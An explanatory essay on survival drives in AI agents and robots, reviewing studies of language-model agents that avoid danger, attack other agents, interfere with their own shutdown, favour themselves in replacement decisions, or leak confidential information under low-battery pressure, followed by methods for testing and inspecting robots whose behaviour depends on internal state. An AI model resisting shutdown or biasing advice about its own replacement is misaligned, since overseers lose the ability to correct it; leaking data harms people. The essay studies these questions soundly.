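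A built-in survival drive is different because staying on is part of what the agent's reward measures. In *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016), for example, a simulated agent whose battery lost 1 percent of its charge at every step learned to stay alive from survival rewards alone. An agent that moved at random never lasted longer than 25 steps.

The two kinds of self-preservation lead to different behaviour in several situations:

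| Situation | Self-preservation as a means to load boxes | Built-in survival drive |
|---|---|---|
| All the boxes are on the truck | No reason to resist shutdown | Still a reason |
| Another robot will finish the job equally well | No reason, if the goal is loaded boxes, whoever loads them | Still a reason |
| A restart would make loading faster | A reason to accept shutdown | Depends on whether the drive counts a restart as survival |

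Removing a robot's internal drives may not stop it from resisting shutdown, because its tasks can also give it a reason to keep running. Man and Damasio propose making self-preservation an agent's overarching goal, which would add a built-in reason to any that its tasks already give it.

The psychologist Peter J. Marshall disputes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim that survival is the most fundamental goal of any agent, according to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, which reports on Marshall's essay. Natural selection may have favoured rabbits that run from foxes, Marshall says, but it doesn't give an individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive. He argues that even if AI systems went through a comparable selection process, this wouldn't establish what continuing to operate means for any one system. He also gives the example of a robot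 vacuum cleaner, which recharges itself because its designers built in that behaviour, and which nobody finds alarming.

### Language models in a world with poison

Language models have no battery, but an experimenter can simulate one for them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (August 2025), Masumori and Ikegami placed models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 computer model in which simple agents compete for resources.

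Each agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid and could see a small area around it. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 from a food source. It died if its energy ran out. The agents could also share energy, reproduce, or attack others and take their energy. They received these rules but no instruction to survive.

In one experiment, the researchers told an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in one condition. In the other, the agent had to cross a poison zone, and the instructions warned that if it stepped there, "you will die soon".

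| Model | Compliance, safe route | Compliance, poison route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Each model probably had six trials per condition, since the rates are all multiples of one sixth. For a single model, a fall from six successes to two could be chance. Across all eight models, compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31, which is very unlikely to be chance. The poison clearly changed what some of the models did, although three of the eight complied every time.

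It is less clear that the models were trying to survive. An agent that dies before reaching the treasure also fails its task, so a model with no preference for survival might still avoid the poison. The three models that always complied made only about half as much progress north as on the safe route, which would fit with agents dying on the way. The experiment would be more informative if the instructions guaranteed that the agent would live long enough to collect the treasure.

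A model might also interpret the warning as advice to avoid the route, since people who call a route deadly usually mean that nobody should take it. The instructions did not specify whether the treasure was worth the agent's life.

### Motive, imitation or cue

In a second experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, and both Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

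The researchers then added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct instead of strategic game-playing. But the energy rules and the consequences of running out were the same in both versions, so the attacks seem to depend heavily on what kind of story the model is continuing.

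The instructions also used the words "die" and "kill", listed each agent's parent and descendants, and asked the model to describe its "thoughts and feelings". The researchers tried milder wording for the attack option and found similar behaviour, so the original wording of that option probably wasn't the cause. The other cues describe a living creature, and a model trained on human writing has learned how living creatures behave in stories.

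Masumori and Ikegami offer a similar explanation. They think human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which models absorb as a normal part of making decisions. They leave open whether the result is real goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

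The behaviour could still do harm if it were only imitation. If a warehouse robot's planner abandons its job because a message sounds like a death threat, the manager has the same problem whether the planner has a survival motive or is imitating a familiar story. Knowing which it is would help predict the behaviour, because imitation should vary with the message's wording, unlike a stable motive.

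Migliarini and colleagues tested sensitivity to an assigned role more directly. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a new AI system scored slightly better than the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

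Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning, had the highest rate at 77.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 3.5 percent. A model that answered at random would produce this pattern a quarter of the time and the opposite pattern just as often, but the opposite pattern was extremely rare. The models were therefore favouring whichever system they had been told they were.

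That resembles a lawyer arguing for a client as much as an agent trying to stay alive. The bias grew when the instructions described the two systems as competitors and shrank when they described the new one as a continuation of the old. More reasoning also reduced the bias. For example, the rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at its highest. A planner with this bias would give poor advice about its own replacement, even if it did nothing to prevent the replacement.

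### Why models have acted against shutdown

Language models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in tests, though the cause is disputed. One of these models controlled a robot dog in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test in which a model learns, partway through a set of maths problems, that it is about to be shut down. The researchers argue that the model's instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and that neither clearly took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84 percent of 1,000 runs when it was simply instructed to allow a shutdown. It complied in every run when it was also told that this took precedence over everything else.

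It still complied every time when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced, and when the shutdown came after it had finished its task. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, gave the same results over 500 runs in each of these conditions. In a small independent replication published by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none with the clearer ones.

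Palisade's follow-up tests found that clearer instructions didn't always end the resistance. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, Grok 4 and o3 still resisted, and models resisted more often when told they would "never run again". That increase is the best evidence for a survival motive in these tests, but the phrase could also be another cue from a familiar kind of story. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's own. They conclude that the results are consistent with a mild preference for self-preservation, but that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

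| Explanation | If shutdown comes after the task | If shutdown clearly has priority | If the model will never run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task | Complies | Complies, unless the task outweighs the instruction | No difference, unless it expected to finish later |
| Ambiguous instructions | Complies | Complies | No difference |
| Self-preservation for its own sake | May resist | May resist | Resists more |
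| Google DeepMind's result | Complied | Complied | Complied |
| Palisade's result | Not reported in these accounts | Some models resisted | More resistance |

The first two explanations are hard to separate, because a clear instruction can resolve both an ambiguity and a conflict that the model already understood. A critic made this point in a comment on Google DeepMind's article, arguing that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is already using Omohundro's reasoning, and that the clearer instruction merely outweighed it. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about one task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the test provided little evidence of such a tendency. The critic saw no need for a separate tendency, since a more capable model could apply the same reasoning to many more tasks.

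Training may strengthen that reasoning. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports Palisade's suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems may be partly responsible, and describes self-preserving behaviour as a possible side effect of pursuing goals competently. It adds that Palisade thinks current models can't plan independently well enough to carry out a self-preservation strategy to any meaningful extent. Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may show more or less of this behaviour.

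The dispute affects how to fix the problem. If ambiguity is the cause, the warehouse manager can add a rule that a stop order takes priority over the boxes. If the planner is reasoning that it must stay on to finish, that rule may cover the stop button but not a software update, a dead radio link or a colleague who unplugs the charger.

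## Testing and inspecting an agent whose behaviour depends on its internal state

A robot rewarded for reducing its drive has more reason to resist stopping when its battery is low, so a test on a full battery is a poor guide to what it would do on a low one. Suppose the warehouse manager gives the robot a rule that stop orders take priority over boxes, and tests it on Monday morning, when its battery is full and its knees are cool. The robot stops at once, but it might not do so in the same aisle on Thursday afternoon, at 16 percent charge.

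The problem arises whenever an internal quantity reaches the software that chooses actions, even if the agent has no drives and the quantity is only one line of text in a planner's prompt. The agent's action then depends on the instruction it was given, the scene and its internal state, but a camera records only the scene.

### How many runs it takes

A robot's behaviour might depend on four internal variables: battery charge, knee temperature, a fatigue signal that builds up over the shift, and uncertainty about its position. If each has five levels, from 0 (comfortable) to 4 (severe), there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and a full test repeats every scenario in all of them. At ten minutes a run, one scenario takes about 104 hours, plus the time to drain the battery and warm up the knees.

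If failures depend on at most two variables at once, 25 runs are enough. The testers run every combination of charge and knee levels. In each run, they set fatigue to the sum of those two levels and uncertainty to the charge level plus twice the knee level, subtracting 5 from any result above 4 until it is 4 or less. For any two variables, each pair of levels then occurs exactly once.

This design can miss a failure that occurs only when three variables combine. When charge and knee temperature are both at level 4, fatigue is at level 3, so the robot never runs with all three at their worst. A robot that drops boxes only in that state would pass all 25 runs.

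| Design | Runs per scenario | Time | Pairs of levels covered | Triples of levels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one variable at a time | 17 | 3 hours | 36% | 10% |
| Cover every pair | 25 | 4 hours | 100% | 20% |
| Cover every triple | 125 | 21 hours | 100% | 100% |
| Test everything | 625 | 104 hours | 100% | 100% |

Testers can also add the combinations that worry them most. A run with all four variables at level 4 takes only ten more minutes.

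These figures hold only if the robot always does the same thing in the same state, which a robot with a language-model planner often doesn't. If the robot fails in 5 percent of runs in one state, testers need 59 runs in that state for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Running each of the 625 combinations 59 times would take more than eight months of continuous testing.

Designers can reduce the problem by limiting what the planner receives. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a farm robot whose planner is OpenAI's o3 model. Software converts the battery's charge into one of three labels (okay, low or critical) before the planner receives it. Four variables with three labels each have only 81 combinations, and a planner that receives "low" at both 14 and 12 percent cannot base different decisions on that difference. The robot's movement can still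 vary under the same label, because a hot motor affects it whatever the planner receives.

### A step-by-step inspection

An inspection begins with a list of every internal variable that can influence an action, along with its range and set point and who may change them. Some variables are easy to miss, such as a language-model planner's message history, and the models in *BioBlue* often failed only after a series of good decisions.

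Control over a set point may also lie somewhere unexpected, such as with the planner or an intruder. Lima and colleagues gave their planner no charging target, so it chose its own, typically 80, 90 or 100 percent, varying between runs. An intruder who could change a set point over the network could change the robot's behaviour without altering the planner. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity.

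The next step is to log these variables with every action. The log should include the raw readings, the robot's estimates, the set points in force, the action the planner selected and the movement that followed. For a language model, it should also include the exact text that described the internal state. In the simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), the software gave the model the sentence "I feel a strong sense of guilt" when an artificial hormone passed a threshold. Anyone who read only the model's replies could mistake a repetition of that sentence for an unprompted report of guilt.

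Keeping the state outside the model makes the log more useful. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent whose emotional state consists of explicit variables that follow fixed rules. The sequence of values is reproducible, although the model's wording still varies. An inspector could therefore recreate the state that preceded an incident and sample the model's responses to it many times.

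The inspector then holds one variable fixed while changing another. For example, the software could receive a constant knee temperature of 40 °C while the reported charge falls from 90 to 10 percent. Motor protection has to keep using the real sensor, or the test could burn out the knee motor. The inspector should also repeat some runs with a battery that really is low. If the robot behaves differently than it did when only the reading was low, another part of it depends on charge and the list is incomplete.

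The format of the information also needs to stay fixed. Masumori and Ikegami found that language-model agents in their simulated world collected two to three times as much energy when they received their surroundings as coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters. A tester who changed the format and the energy level together couldn't tell which had altered the behaviour.

### Removing the links

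The fourth step is ablation, which means removing part of a system to find out what it contributes. Candia-Rivera proposes comparing versions of an agent with each of his three modules alone, each pair of modules, and all three. Adding a version with none of the modules makes eight. He also proposes a control version in which the internal variables are present but don't influence anticipation or exploration. This would separate the benefit of having the variables from the benefit of coupling them to the rest of the agent.

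His main prediction is that the modules together improve performance by more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose an agent with no modules succeeds in 50 percent of runs, one with only the homeostatic module in 60 percent, and one with only the allostatic module in 55 percent. If the gains added up, an agent with both would succeed in 65 percent. A result of 80 percent would support his prediction, but with 100 runs per version, the extra 15 points would have a standard error of about 10, so they could easily be chance. Cutting that error to 5 points takes about 400 runs per version, or 3,200 runs for all eight versions.

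Inspectors also need to decide whether to remove a link before or after training, because the results can differ, as they did for Gu and colleagues' humanoid. Retraining the robot without the link shows whether it needed the link at all, while removing the link after training shows what happens if the link breaks during use.

An overseer can also learn something when removing a signal doesn't change the agent's behaviour. If the robot still slows down at low charge after the inspector disconnects the charge reading, it may be inferring the charge from something else, such as weaker motors.

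### Disturbance and drift

Candia-Rivera suggests testing recovery with sudden loads on the motors, noisy sensors, restricted resources and unexpected inputs. The tester measures how quickly the internal variables return to their ranges, how often and how far they leave them, and how much they vary over a long run. For example, the tester might add 5 kg to the warehouse robot's box and time how long the knee takes to cool to its usual temperature.

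These measures need an accompanying task score, because an agent can regulate itself well without completing its task, as Metoyer's agent did with the free reset action. Candia-Rivera therefore proposes testing the complete system under both disturbances and changed conditions, and measuring the trade-off between stability and performance.

His measures of anticipation include calibration error, the gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate. If the robot reports an 80 percent chance of reaching the charger on 50 occasions and gets there on only 30, its error at that confidence level is 20 percentage points. He also wants to measure whether an agent declines to act when it should. A tester should count both the times the robot gave up on a trip it could have made and the times it set out and got stranded.

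The last step is to look for drift over long runs, because good regulation can hide it. As a knee joint wears and friction increases, the robot can keep the knee at 60 °C by walking more slowly. The temperature log then looks normal for months while the walking speed falls from 1.2 to 0.9 m/s. Inspectors should therefore track both the variable and how much the robot changes its behaviour to keep it steady. They could repeat the same 25 runs every month and compare the results.

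Changing the planner model requires new tests, even if the body and set points stay the same. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, agents using GPT-4.1 mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those using GPT-4o kept exploring.

Researchers have tried some of these steps in simulation. Dulberg and colleagues, for example, fixed one of their agents' internal levels. But Candia-Rivera hasn't run his comparison of complete and partial agents, so it is unknown whether the modules help one another as he predicts, or whether the combined system is harder to predict than its parts.

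### Language models on robots with low batteries

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can direct a real robot in a home or office. The researchers, from Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. At each step the model chose one action, such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photo, sending a message or docking with the charger. The models were given five separate tasks based on delivering butter, and a sixth that combined them.

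Each model attempted each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 12 of 30 runs, or 40 percent. Three people who didn't know the building steered the robot through the same tools and averaged 95 percent. No model detected that the person waiting for the butter had left their desk. When a task required waiting until the person had taken the butter, the models succeeded in 3 of 30 runs, and Grok 4 once left for the charger six seconds after announcing that it had arrived. Newer models may do better.

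The researchers cleared the message history between tasks and started every run with enough battery. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the scores apply only to that internal condition.

Sharrock and colleagues varied the battery level in a separate test of harmful requests. They let the charge run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it if the model shared confidential information from an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen. GPT-5 refused to share the text but gave the laptop's location to someone who offered to come and close it.

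Neither result shows that a low battery weakened the models' caution, because Sharrock and colleagues report no comparison with a full battery and a working charger. The researchers suggest that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, in which case it might have sent the picture whatever the battery level. A better test would vary the battery, the charger and the offer independently. With two settings for each, that gives eight conditions, or 160 runs at 20 per condition.

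The idea for this test came from an accident during early development. The robot's battery was running down, its dock had malfunctioned, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 kept receiving instructions to redock. In its first two replies, the model reported the failure and recommended that a person check the dock. By about the twentieth attempt, it was producing pages of mock error messages, a request for a "robot exorcism", notes from a therapy session and a musical about docking.

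The battery reading alone can't explain why the model's writing changed so much, because the charge in the published log was 19 percent both at the first failed docking attempt and in the musical. Between the two, more failed attempts and more of the model's own replies had accumulated. Repeating the failed docking at 90 percent charge would show whether the low battery contributed at all.

The text is poor evidence of an inner state. It borrows a line from the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a tune from *Cats*, which suggests a model continuing a comic script. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. Asking another model to judge doesn't solve the problem, because models can disagree. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), models that assessed identical records of agents' behaviour disagreed about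 whether the records indicated experience.

Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capitals and emojis after each failed attempt, but its response was much milder than the earlier outburst. Whatever caused the original behaviour, it was a practical fault because the robot remained off its charger. A rule that stopped the attempts after the third failure and called a person would have dealt with it.

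Lima and colleagues' farm robot handled low charge much better, although only in simulation. They started the battery low and made it drain quickly while the robot visited three places to scan plants. In repeated trials, the planner interrupted the mission, sent the robot back to the shelter to charge, and then resumed where it had stopped. The robot's charger worked and its instructions described the shelter, so the result doesn't conflict with *Butter-Bench*. Lima and colleagues don't report the number of trials or the success rate.

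The test also shows why the timing of a change matters. The planner could check for events only between actions, so if the charge became low during a drive, the robot finished the drive first. At 1 m/s, a robot whose battery crossed the threshold ten seconds into a two-minute drive could go another 110 m away from its charger. A test that always set the charge before the robot moved would miss this delay.

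When the same kind of planner tried to pick up a screwdriver with a physical robot's arm, it chose a grasp that would have hit the table, so a person pressed the emergency stop. The planner correctly waited until the person released the stop, but then it kept trying to pick up the same screwdriver until the person asked for a different tool. The stop had interrupted the movement without changing the plan, so testers should also check what a robot does after someone releases the stop.

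These robot trials are too small and too different from one another to establish whether resource pressure makes language models less safe. Evidence from text-only tests isn't much stronger. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two studies of self-preservation and rated their evidence as weakly positive. Both used obvious threats, so the results could reflect the design of the scenarios. Neither study looked for subtler behaviour such as gathering resources. A warehouse robot, for example, might keep recharging to full long before it needs to.

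### What a body does to predictability

A body puts firm limits on what an agent can do. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot can't get more than 3 m away in two seconds, and its motors can't exceed their maximum torque. It is in one place at a time, whereas a software agent can act on computers in several countries within a second. People can see the robot, and a locked door keeps it out of a room. An inspector can therefore calculate the outer limits of its behaviour without understanding its planner.

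The list of permitted actions can narrow these limits further. When told to fly to Paris, Lima and colleagues' robot refused and explained why. When asked for a somersault, it refused and offered driving patterns instead, but it had no command for performing those either.

Explicit drives also help inspectors, who can read a drive for charge as a number and compare it with its set point. A language model's preferences can't be read directly in this way. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tries to measure one indirectly, by comparing models' behaviour under threat with a pattern in their internal activity linked to self-preservation. But even a readable drive doesn't specify an action. A drive of 10 shows how far the robot is from its set points, but the inspector still has to test whether it will go to the charger, slow down or carry on.

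Within the physical limits, a body makes individual movements harder to predict. A box that sits 2 mm further forward may slip out of the gripper, and a worn ankle responds differently to the same command. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats hardware drift and failures that cross between layers as problems in their own right.

*Butter-Bench* describes a failure that involved both planning and movement control. The robot tried to drive down stairs until the researchers told the model that it had wheels. Later, it sometimes approached stairs to photograph them and warn people, and its poor control of small movements took it over the edge. Someone who had read only the model's plan would not have expected the fall.

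Learned controllers add to the difficulty because inspectors can't predict how a network like Helix 02's System 0 will behave by reading it. They also have to test it with hot motors and worn joints, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that large pretrained models have become the default for robot manipulation, but most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks in specific settings. It advises against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does.

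The risk of irreversible harm also limits testing. A tester can restore a software agent from a saved copy after every failure and run it 59 times in its worst state. A humanoid that falls with a hot knee and an almost empty battery may need a new leg, and nobody should stand nearby to test how it treats people in that condition. Testers can use simulation, crash mats and dummies, but each makes the test less like real warehouse conditions. Without a deliberate effort, testers will do the fewest real runs in the states where failure is most likely.
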